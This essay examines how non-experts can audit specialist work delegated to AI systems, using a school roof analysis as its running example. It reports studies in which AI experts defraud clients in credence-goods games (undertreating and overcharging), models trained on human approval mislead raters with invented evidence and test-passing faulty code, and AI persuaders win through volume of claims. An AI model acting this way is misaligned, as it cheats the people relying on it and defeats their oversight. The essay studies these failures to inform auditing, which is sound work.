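# Whether People Can Audit Specialist Knowledge They Delegate to AI Systems

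## What it means to audit knowledge one does not have

People who need specialist knowledge they lack usually get it from someone else, such as a doctor, engineer or lawyer. Many now get it from AI systems, which write medical summaries, structural calculations and legal memoranda for people who could not have produced them and cannot tell a good one from a bad one by reading it. Philosophers have long studied a closely related problem, expert testimony, asking when it is reasonable to believe something because an expert said it. Economists study how people buy services they cannot judge, and AI researchers treat the problem as one of oversight. All of them want to know how someone can check work without having the knowledge that went into it.

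Suppose a facilities manager for a school district has to decide whether the roof of a gymnasium built in 1974 can carry solar panels. She gives an AI system the old drawings, the panel maker's data sheet and some photographs, and within an hour it produces a twenty-page structural analysis. According to the analysis, the roof can carry the panels if a contractor stiffens four of the trusses. She has run school buildings for fifteen years but has never calculated the load on a truss. If she approves the work and the roof fails, she and the district will be accountable.

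The manager is the *principal*, the person or organisation that delegates a task and answers for the result. She lacks *domain knowledge*, the specialist knowledge needed to produce or judge an answer in a field. That makes her what the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a *novice*: someone who either has no opinions in a field or does not trust them enough to judge other people's claims by them. A novice in one field may be knowledgeable in others. The manager is not a novice about school budgets, and an eminent cardiologist would be one about the roof. Goldman also assumes that the novice stays a novice. The manager could in principle train as an engineer, but she lacks the time, money or ability to do so before she has to decide.

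An *audit* is a check, during or after delegated work, that gives the principal evidence on whether the work is right. A structural engineer in the manager's position would rate the system by comparing the analysis with her own views about trusses, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. The manager has no such views, so she needs evidence from another source.

### Four things to check

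When the manager asks whether the analysis is right, she could be asking several things. She may want to know that the answer is true, meaning that the strengthened roof will hold, or that the reasoning supports the answer. Either can be the case without the other. If the system assumed weaker steel than the builders used and also underestimated the snow, the two mistakes could cancel out, and a true answer would rest on a bad calculation. A flawless calculation will give a false answer if somebody cut through a truss in 1991 to make room for a duct and never updated the drawings, and rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

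She may also want to know that the source is competent and honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a hearer as having to take the word of a speaker who is "capable of lies, deception, error, and poor or misleading expression". A test of competence may catch errors but completely miss lies, and a test of honesty may do the reverse. For example, a system could pass an engineering exam, work out that the trusses were too weak, and still report that they were fine because its training had rewarded answers people wanted to hear.

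Developers already measure an AI system's knowledge and honesty separately, at least roughly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports almost the same score for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hard science exam (96.0% against 94.6%), but it also reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. This is only a loose proxy for honesty, because a system can misdescribe its abilities without lying and the measurements are the developer's own.

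### What a novice can and cannot assess

Goldman's most useful tool here is his distinction between *esoteric* and *exoteric* statements in an expert's argument. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to verify them, now or later. The manager's analysis contains both kinds of statement.

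| Statement in the analysis | Status for the manager | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The roof has fourteen trusses | Exoteric | She can count them |
| Panels and frames add 15 kg per square metre | Exoteric | She can check the data sheet or weigh a panel |
| Nobody has altered the trusses since 1974 | Exoteric, with some effort | She can climb into the roof space and look |
| The joint above the north door is the weakest point of the roof | Esoteric | She understands the statement but cannot assess it |
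| Under drifted snow the bottom chords reach 92% of allowable tension | Esoteric | She does not know what the terms mean |
| The roof will sag less than 10 mm once the panels are up | Esoteric now, exoteric later | Anyone with a measuring device can check after the installation |

The exoteric rows are worth the manager's time, since checking one of them would catch the duct. But Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a large share of the premises in any expert's argument. He adds that a novice is badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, even when she accepts all of them. When the manager confirms the number of trusses and the weight of the panels, she has checked the inputs to the calculation but learned nothing about whether it was the right calculation to do.

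The last row of the table shows that an esoteric statement can become exoteric. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. The prediction is esoteric for ordinary people in the year 2000, who could only guess whether it is true. It is exoteric for ordinary people in Santa Fe on the day, who can see whether the eclipse happens. Whether a statement is esoteric therefore depends on who is judging it and when. Similarly, someone who has no idea what is wrong with an air-conditioning system can still see that it runs again after the technician's visit. Such successes are unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands.

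How much this helps depends on when the statement becomes exoteric. The manager can measure the sag next month, but the claim she cares about most, that the roof will survive the worst snowfall in fifty years, becomes exoteric during that snowfall, when it is too late to withhold approval. She would learn little about it from ten mild winters without a collapse. Many delegated questions are probably more like the snowfall than the air conditioner. Examples include a drug's effect over twenty years, a contract clause that matters only in a bankruptcy, and a security flaw nobody has yet exploited.

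### Can a layman tell a doctor from a pretender?

Plato raises this problem in *Charmides*, where Socrates and Critias come to treat temperance as a kind of knowledge about knowledge, which lets the temperate man tell what he and other people know and do not know. Socrates asks whether such a man, with no training in medicine, could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and argues that he could not. Medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease. Anyone who wants to test a doctor as a doctor therefore has to find out whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right, which requires knowing medicine. So only a doctor, he concludes, can test a doctor, in the way that craftsmen can recognise others of their own craft.

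Socrates says that if he were wrong, people would do only what they knew how to do, hand everything else to those who knew, and detect every false doctor, pilot or general. The manager hopes for more or less the same when she delegates. *The Argument from Benefit*, a chapter of a commentary on the dialogue, notes a possible joke in the staging. At the start, Critias had told young Charmides that Socrates was a doctor and thought he was playing a trick, but if Socrates' argument is sound, Critias could not have known whether his claim was false.

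The weak step in Socrates' argument is the claim that nobody can tell whether a doctor acts rightly without knowing medicine. Goldman's repair cases are counterexamples, because a patient can observe for himself that he was ill, that the doctor treated him, and that he is now well. But Goldman also requires that treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, which weakens the counterexamples, since a single patient does not know how quickly he would have recovered on his own. A layman can judge an expert's work without the expert's knowledge when the results are visible and there is something to compare them with. The manager has neither for the roof before she has to sign.

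### Hardwig and blind trust

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from the same helplessness but draws a less sceptical conclusion. He describes a layman, B, who believes a proposition because he has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B has not done the research, and he may be unable to do it or to assess, or even understand, A's evidence. Hardwig thinks B's belief is still rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and would become more so as the culture's knowledge grew.

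The drawback is that B's reasons support the claim that A knows what he is talking about and, on Hardwig's view, are not evidence for the proposition itself. If the manager learns that her AI system has an excellent record with trusses, she has better grounds for believing its conclusion, but the engineering case for this roof does not get any stronger. (Hardwig admits in a footnote that some philosophers would call B's reasons evidence too. He insists only that they depend on A's.) Checks on competence and honesty all have the same limit. They assess the source, which can pass them all and still give a wrong answer.

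Hardwig argues that a layman can do little to check an expert. He might expose a few of the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on more experts. He can also raise objections, but experts have to judge whether they are any good. Hardwig concludes that a rational layman will usually defer. The main exception is when the layman has grounds to think that the expert is biased or acting in bad faith. Hardwig thinks such grounds matter more to laymen than to the expert's colleagues, because colleagues can test a biased expert's arguments on their merits.

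Experts are in the same position towards each other. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of photons produced charmed particles. About fifty physicists spent roughly fifty person-years collecting the data. Five regional groups then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and no single person could have run the experiment. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the group and to none of its members.

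The word "blind" comes from a later, 1991 paper in which, by Goldman's account, Hardwig first called trust in experts "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualification. Goldman objects that the word suggests a layman cannot be justified in trusting an expert at all. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. Goldman and Hardwig are closer than this objection suggests, since Hardwig's B has reasons of that sort. They disagree about how much a novice can find out unaided. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence, from the experts' arguments to their track records, but still calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) starts from Hardwig's cases and proposes a way in which trust itself can ground knowledge.

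One part of Hardwig's account is hard to apply to AI systems. B's confidence rests on good reasons to believe that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. A licence, a job history and a site visit all help a manager judge whether a human engineer has done so. With an AI system, the manager needs some reason to think that it performed the structural calculation and did not just produce text that looks like the write-up of one, and a polished twenty-page document is weak evidence either way.

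### Overseeing systems that know more

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. Anyone who proposes such a method faces a version of the novice's problem, because somebody has to know the right answers to tell whether the method works. *Sandwiching* is an experimental design that gets around this by having non-experts supervise a system that knows more than they do and experts then score the result. It is named for the system's position between the two groups. A sandwiching version of the roof case would give the same analysis to fifty facilities managers, have them use the method under test to accept or reject it, and have structural engineers grade their decisions afterwards. The engineers must not help the managers decide, or the experiment would measure the engineers' knowledge instead of the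 method.

The GPQA benchmark gives some idea of how far such methods have to go. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be questions that a capable outsider could not simply look up. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

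By comparison, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, and between 92.6% and 95.3% for the five other models in its table. Human and model scores are not strictly comparable, because the Diamond questions were selected partly by how people answered them: the expert checkers were right and most non-experts were wrong. Still, the models score far above the non-experts and very likely above most individual experts. This makes sandwiching harder, because it needs experts who know more than the system.

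Newer GPQA Diamond scores are hard to find, apparently because the test no longer separates the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy evaluation. A successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* does not list GPQA among the model's launch benchmarks.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the gap. GPQA measures whether people can answer a question, while an audit only requires them to check someone else's answer, which may be easier. GPQA also uses questions designed to stump outsiders, so the gap is partly by design, and an ordinary question about a roof may give a novice more to work with.

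A high score on GPQA also doesn't make a system reliable about everything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), the best model on a test of factual recall and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. All of these scores are evidence about the competence of the source. If a system gets 96 out of 100 answers right, a principal who has all 100 cannot tell from the score which four are wrong.

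## Why a client who cannot judge the work may not get the expertise it pays for

If four answers in a hundred are wrong and the manager cannot find them, spending more may not solve the problem. The school district could pay for a stronger AI system, or for a consultancy that promises to review the system's work, but the manager would have to choose the system or consultancy with the same limited knowledge of trusses that kept her from finding the errors.

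### Why more money may not help

In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that "when non-experts cannot distinguish true expertise from noise, money cannot buy expertise", even for the richest and most powerful buyers. His first example is the president of the United States, who can order people to do things but cannot order GDP to rise. Some set of orders would probably raise it, and somebody may know which, but the president cannot tell that person from the millions who wrongly claim to know. Wentworth's second example is Jeff Bezos. There is probably a way to spend a billion dollars that would produce a cure for cancer within five years, but Bezos cannot pick out the person who knows it from the thousands who say they do.

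Raising the fee does not solve this problem, because it attracts pretenders as well as experts. A lie detector would not help much either, since many pretenders believe they have the expertise.

Wentworth has since applied the argument to a plan some AI researchers favour, which is to have AI systems do AI safety research. Here the client is the developer, who decides which behaviour to train or prompt for. A developer who cannot tell good alignment research from a convincing imitation cannot reliably reward the good kind. Trial and error doesn't solve this problem, because it only works when somebody notices the errors.

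In Wentworth's example, a person asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of a proposed action. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss hears that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. The inspection was accurate, but nobody noticed that the answer was unrelated to whether the action would turn out well. Wentworth thinks that the main limit on this kind of outsourcing is how well the client understands the problem, and that even partly improving that understanding helps.

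### Is checking easier than doing?

Some of Wentworth's readers replied that this argument proves too much, because people successfully outsource intellectual work all the time, and most office jobs consist of such work. No individual could design every part of an iPhone or an airliner, yet both work. In these readers' view, outsourcing succeeds because it is often easier to become confident that work is right than to do it.

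Wentworth answers that most successes have other explanations. Often the client could have done the job, or is buying a standard product that other experts monitor. Placebos easily fool patients, for instance, but doctors have some idea of what other doctors' treatments should do. He also describes his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he still could not get a good one, because he could not identify a competent developer in advance or afford to keep paying for new apps until one worked.

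AI systems weaken that last point. A system can write ten versions of the app in an afternoon, so a client who can recognise a bad app can keep rejecting them. But retrying only helps with faults the client can see. If he retries until he is satisfied, he selects for versions that look good to him, and these may still have faults he cannot see.

Computer scientists have a precise version of the readers' point. Every problem in the class NP has a quick procedure for checking a proposed solution, but most theorists believe that some of these problems have no quick procedure for finding one. A problem belongs to NP only if it has such a check, though, and a lot of the work people delegate comes with no guarantee of one. Three requests the manager might make of an AI system show how much the ease of checking varies.

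While the gymnasium is closed, she needs a timetable that fits sixty classes into nine rooms without putting any teacher in two places at once. Making one by hand might take her a week, but she can check one in a few minutes with a spreadsheet, without knowing anything about scheduling algorithms. The readers are clearly right about this task, at least if she only wants a timetable without clashes. It would be harder for her to confirm that no better timetable exists.

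She also needs a forecast of how much electricity the panels will generate in their first year. She can easily check it against the meter when the year is over, but by then the district will have bought the panels, so the check helps mainly with her next purchase. She must also compare the reading with something else, such as the output of panels at a neighbouring school, or she may blame the forecast for a shortfall caused by cloudy weather.

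The advice to stiffen four trusses is much harder for the manager to check. If the contractor does the work and the roof stands for thirty years, the stiffening may have saved it or may have been a waste of money. Another engineer could redo the calculation, but the manager will never learn which is true from the roof itself, because there will be no identical gymnasium without the stiffening to compare it with.

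Whether checking is easier than doing depends on the task. It is easier when the client can observe some difference between a correct answer and an incorrect one before deciding. Another of Wentworth's readers noticed that this is a problem for him too. If people cannot recognise a good solution to AI alignment from a machine, they presumably can't recognise one from a human researcher either, and then both plans fail. Wentworth answers that people's understanding can grow, and that they can delegate more as it does.

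### Credence goods

Economists call work like the truss stiffening a *credence good*. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973 for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repairs, medical treatment and legal advice are common examples. The trouble usually starts because the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the solution, and can cheat the client in three ways.

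| Type of fraud | In the roof case | If the client can verify what the expert did | If the expert is liable for solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Four trusses need stiffening and the contractor stiffens one | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Overtreatment | One truss needs stiffening and the contractor stiffens four | Still possible | Possible, but the expert gains nothing by it |
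| Overcharging | The contractor stiffens one truss and bills for four | Ruled out | Still possible |

Verifying here means seeing which service the expert provided, not judging whether it was the right one. The manager can verify the work on the trusses by climbing into the roof space and counting.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, gives a numerical version of the standard model by the economists Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer. A client has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. A cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A client who doesn't hire an expert gets 1.6. Several experts compete by posting a price for each treatment.

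With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, *p*. Clients expect this. They have an even chance of a solution, so they get 5 − *p* on average, and they will pay at most 3 because prices are whole numbers. Competition drives the price down to 3. Each client then gets 2 on average and each expert gets 1 per client, but no big problems are solved.

Verifiability prevents overcharging directly, and in the model it also prevents the other two frauds through its effect on prices. Suppose an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one, and makes a profit of 1 on either. The expert then has no reason to recommend the wrong treatment. Clients can see this from the price list, and they avoid experts whose prices make cheating profitable. The average client now gets 5. This result assumes that experts are honest when they have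 nothing to gain from cheating.

Under liability, experts have to solve the problem, so they cannot undertreat. They charge everyone the higher price, which competition pushes down to 5, and the average client again gets 5. Overtreatment would cost the expert 4 more and bring in no extra revenue, because the expert can already charge the higher price for treating a small problem.

Human markets only partly follow the model. When Erlei ran the game with about 300 people in each role, most experts were honest even without rules, though roughly 30% intended to cheat at least one client. With liability, the share of clients who bought rose from about 65% to almost 80%, but verifiability made no difference. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), clients often punished undertreatment by switching experts, but overtreatment had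 little or no effect on their choices. That makes sense if overtreated clients mostly just see that their problem is gone.

### AI systems as the expert

Erlei then replaced the human experts with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, instructed to maximise the earnings of the person it was playing for. With no rules, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Between 44% and 50% of human clients bought from it, compared with 66% for human experts. The market produced about 38% of the possible gains, compared with 61% with human experts. Under a liability rule, total gains no longer differed.

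The most worrying result came from a version of the model that had been given 300 records of people playing the game. It set prices that earned the same profit on both treatments, which is a sign of honesty under the theory, and about two-thirds of clients bought from it when they could verify the treatment. It then undertreated every client with a big problem, although it gained nothing from this. Predicting a seller's behaviour from its incentives is sensible with people, but it can badly mislead clients when a system cheats without profiting.

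Telling clients the model's objective helped a lot. Erlei let human experts choose this objective, such as maximising their own payoff or the combined payoff of expert and client. With no other rules, the market produced 74% of the possible gains when clients could see the objective and 52% when they could not. But the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one, and the manager has no such guarantee about a commercial system.

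In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, as both expert and client. Without rules, the expert's plan was always to undertreat and overcharge, even when the researchers gave it no objective. Instructing it in one sentence to care about fairness or the combined payoff removed most of the fraud. When the same agents met for sixteen rounds, the clients soon bought from almost any expert whose prices were low enough, and the cheating continued. Letting clients recognise experts from earlier rounds raised total income in the market when the experts had no stated objective, but lowered it when their objective was selfish.

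These experiments are weak evidence about how an AI system would treat the manager. The prompts told the models to act as players in a game and, when there was no liability, added that they had no legal obligation to solve the client's problem. Neither model is close to the best available in late 2026. The models' sensitivity to a single sentence matters more, because the client of a real service usually cannot see the instructions the operator gave the system.

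### How many audits deter a false claim?

A client who cannot check everything can still make cheating unprofitable by checking at random. Suppose an expert gains *G* from a false claim. The client audits each claim with probability *a*, an audit exposes a false claim with probability *d*, and an exposed expert pays a penalty *F*. The expert collects *G* for certain and expects to lose *a* × *d* × *F*, so a false claim does not pay if

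*a* × *d* × *F* > *G*.

If the gain is 100, audits expose half of false claims and the penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty for each audited false claim is 500. The client therefore has to audit more than 20% of claims for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. If the client audited only 10%, the expert would pay 50 on average and still come out 50 ahead. If audits exposed only one false claim in four, the client would have to audit more than 40% of claims. If they exposed one in ten or fewer, even auditing every claim would not be enough.

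The formula holds only if audits never reject honest work. If they reject it with probability *f*, honest experts sometimes pay penalties too, which makes honesty less worthwhile, and the condition becomes *a* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* > *G*. With *f* at 0.1, the audit rate needed in the example rises from 20% to 25%. If the manager audited structural analyses by reading them, she would probably reject sound ones about as often as unsound ones, because she can't judge the work. Then *d* − *f* would be close to zero, and no affordable number of audits would deter dishonesty.

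She could instead pay a structural engineer to examine one analysis in five, chosen at random. The district would then pay for only a fifth of the engineering review it would otherwise need, but it would still have to find a competent engineer. A licence helps with this because other engineers have already done some of the judging of the holder's competence.

Deterrence also works only on experts who know a claim is false or could find out by taking more care. Audits don't deter Wentworth's sincere pretenders, because they expect to pass every one.

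### Who pays when the expert is an AI?

The penalty has to fall on someone who has something to lose and can change what the expert does. A human engineer can lose money, a licence and a reputation. An AI system has no savings or licence. If the manager catches a false claim and cancels her subscription, the company that sells the system bears the loss.

She could try to make the seller liable. A seller does not decide to make each false claim and may not know about most of them, so the threat of a penalty would work mainly by giving it a reason to test and train its systems more carefully. That could still help a lot. But Erlei and Meub point out that liability is often difficult or impossible to enforce, because clients cannot prove fraud or negligence. Both sets of experiments tested perfectly enforced liability, using a rule that made undertreatment impossible. A lawsuit over a twenty-page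 analysis would probably achieve less.

Another option is to have a licensed engineer sign the analysis. The engineer has a lot to lose if it is wrong, so will sensibly want to check it first, which uses up some of the savings from delegating it. If nobody else accepts the penalty, it stays with the manager and the district, who are responsible for the roof. The manager then has a strong reason to audit the analysis, but the penalty has no effect on the system.

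A developer can also penalise a system during training by giving it a lower reward when a human rater catches a false claim. The audit condition then roughly applies, with rewards in place of money. However, training can satisfy the raters either by making false claims rarer or by making them harder to catch, which lowers *d*.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under a standard training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The researchers compared small models before and after such training on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. For the programs, the reward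 came from passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to judge the answers about passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. They did not know whether the work came from a model before or after the training.

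After training, the judges' approval rose by 6 or 9 percentage points on the passages, depending on how the researchers produced the reward, and by 14 points on the programs. The models' accuracy barely changed. In one version of the passage task, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, that share rose by 18 points. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages, and wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

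The chance that a judge would reject a wrong answer about a passage fell from 59% to 35%. If the penalty were ten times the gain and there were no false alarms, a client relying on those judges would have to audit about 29% of answers instead of 17% to meet the audit condition.

Those numbers now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. This doesn't show that the effect is absent from the other experiments, but the figures are a poor guide to how large it is in systems that companies train properly. They object to the evidence that the models learned to mislead people in this study, but do not dispute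 that training a system on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead the people who approve.

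## Judging the expert instead of the answer

Random audits need somebody who can recognise a bad analysis, and the manager can't. But she can look for evidence about the system that produced the analysis. Suppose she gives the drawings to a second AI system from a different developer. The original, System A, concludes that the roof will carry the panels once a contractor stiffens four trusses. System B concludes that it won't, even then. At least one is wrong, and she has to decide which to believe, if either.

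Goldman calls this the novice/2-experts problem. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five sources of similar evidence about intellectual experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who rate or certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

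### Winning the argument

The manager can ask each system to respond to the other's analysis and read the exchange. Goldman thinks she could learn from it in two ways, one of which is *direct argumentative justification*. In this kind of justification, she gains good reason to believe an argument's premises and to think they support its conclusion, which gives her good reason to believe the conclusion. This works only if she can assess the premises. If System B's argument depends on the roof having twelve trusses, she can count them, find fourteen, and reject the argument, but she can't check a claim about bottom chords herself.

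*Indirect argumentative justification* treats the way the experts argue as evidence of how much they know. Because System A argues better, the manager infers that it has more expertise, which would best explain its performance. She then infers that its conclusion is more likely to be true.

System A shows what Goldman calls *dialectical superiority* if it offers a rebuttal to all of System B's evidence and System B never manages to rebut System A's. The manager can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but she can see which system offers them. Goldman regards this as a reasonable but inconclusive sign that System A has more information or a better method for using it.

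Quick, smooth replies might be a further sign, since they suggest that the expert has already thought about the objection. Goldman trusts this sign much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Guerrero goes further in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, arguing that a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even without a real answer, and that a novice who wasn't following the content would never notice. If so, people can fake dialectical superiority almost as easily as polish.

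Without coaching, language models can write a fluent reply to almost any objection in seconds, even when no good reply exists. The manager therefore learns very little from the fact that System A had a fluent reply.

### AI systems against champion debaters

The best evidence on how well AI systems argue comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them. The chat typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral.

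The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI still moved participants 4.1 points further than they did, and the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

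In a separate experiment with real money, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the neutral chat, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from speed. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

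Across the 13 groups of persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so accuracy does not seem to have made the claims persuasive. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

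In large experiments published in 2025, Hackenburg and others found that the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more for persuasion than the model's scale, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

These experiments don't directly test Goldman's criterion. Each conversation had only one persuader, so nobody watched two experts rebut each other, and policy opinions are not much like truss calculations. Changing someone's mind is also different from showing dialectical superiority. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

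Even so, these results badly weaken the inference that whoever wins an argument knows more. That inference holds only if greater knowledge is the best explanation for the better performance. The limits on length and speed lowered the models' persuasiveness by 4.2 points without removing any of their knowledge, so a large difference in performance can come from speed and length alone.

Goldman's own test may have the same weakness. In a written debate with a human engineer, System A could make 37 claims while the engineer was answering three, and the other 34 would look like claims the engineer couldn't rebut. Two AI systems would be more evenly matched in speed, but one might still win because its developer had trained it to argue well. A later section covers attempts to design debates that favour the side that is right.

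### Agreement among other experts

The manager could ask more systems and go with the majority, but Goldman warns that numbers alone mean little. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no support to his opinion. The same is true of a less slavish follower who is just as likely to agree with the guru when he is wrong as when he is right. (A later section gives the mathematics.)

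A second expert's agreement adds support when she would have had some chance of catching the first expert's mistake, either by gathering her own evidence or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasons before accepting them. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* reports a reply by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that experts almost always check each other's work to some extent, so extra agreement usually adds some support.

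AI systems are less clearly independent in this way. Five copies of System A would be close to Goldman's guru and his followers. Systems from different developers are probably more independent, but they may have learned from many of the same textbooks and web pages, or from each other's output. The manager generally can't find out how much they have in common, so if all five approved the roof, she would not know whether she had five independent opinions or closer to one.

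Disagreement between AI systems is easier to use than agreement. When two systems contradict each other, a person who knows no engineering can still tell that at least one of them is wrong.

### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement. The people who award it vouch that the holder has mastered the methods and knows the facts they consider fundamental to the field. The manager relies on their judgment when she hires a licensed engineer, although she has never seen the exam.

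An AI system's closest equivalent to a credential is a test result. GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond is impressive, but the questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and the developer reported the score itself. Guerrero warns of similar problems with credentials. Someone can use a qualification in one field to suggest expertise in another that outsiders can't tell apart from it, and organisations that issue credentials may have financial reasons to be generous. He mentions professional ratings in which nearly everyone is "excellent".

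Passing an engineering exam may also be weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. The exam covers a small part of the job, but examiners can rely on long experience of how people who pass it go on to perform. They have much less experience with AI systems, which may be strong and weak in quite different areas. A better credential would be a test on old drawings of real roofs, set and marked by structural engineers who don't work for the developer. The manager could find out who marked the test even though she couldn't mark it herself.

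### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should prefer an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which found that published research on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofit organisations funded it, compared with 5% when drug companies did. The gap would be a good reason to read the companies' studies more sceptically. It doesn't prove that they were wrong, since companies might fund research mainly on drugs that look promising.

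A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence, so it is useful for her to check them. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to find, because every expert she might consult shares it. Guerrero thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to experts with something to gain. Much of their work on testimony assumes a stranger with no reason to mislead, such as a passer-by giving directions. Mechanics, lawyers and politicians know more than the people they advise and also profit from being believed. Disclosure doesn't help much here, because everyone already knows that mechanics make money from repairs, and a second mechanic would have the same interest as the first.

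The manager has several sets of interests to consider when she relies on an AI system. The developer wants her to keep subscribing. A company that builds a product on the system may write its own aims into the system's instructions. Training may have rewarded the system for answers that users liked. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

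She can check some of this. If System A came free with a quotation from a solar panel company, she should heavily discount its approval of the roof. But she probably can't see the system's instructions, and one sentence of instructions removed most of the fraud in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets.

She also shouldn't assume that System B is unbiased just because it gave the unwelcome answer. A developer worried about lawsuits might train its system to reject any roof it was unsure about. If both developers trained their systems to please customers, comparing the two systems would not reveal their shared bias.

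### Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, at least where novices can now check the expert's past claims. A few verified experts can also vouch for many others. For example, a manager with good evidence that one engineer is competent has some reason to trust the people that engineer trained or recommends. But novices often can't get the records when they need them. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses.

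Besides an expert's record of being right, Guerrero recommends checking what he calls epistemic integrity. Bad signs include faking data, refusing to disclose methods, repeating claims after they have been refuted, and claiming expertise outside one's field. An expert with an excellent record of success can still lie when lying benefits them, so ideally a novice would have both records.

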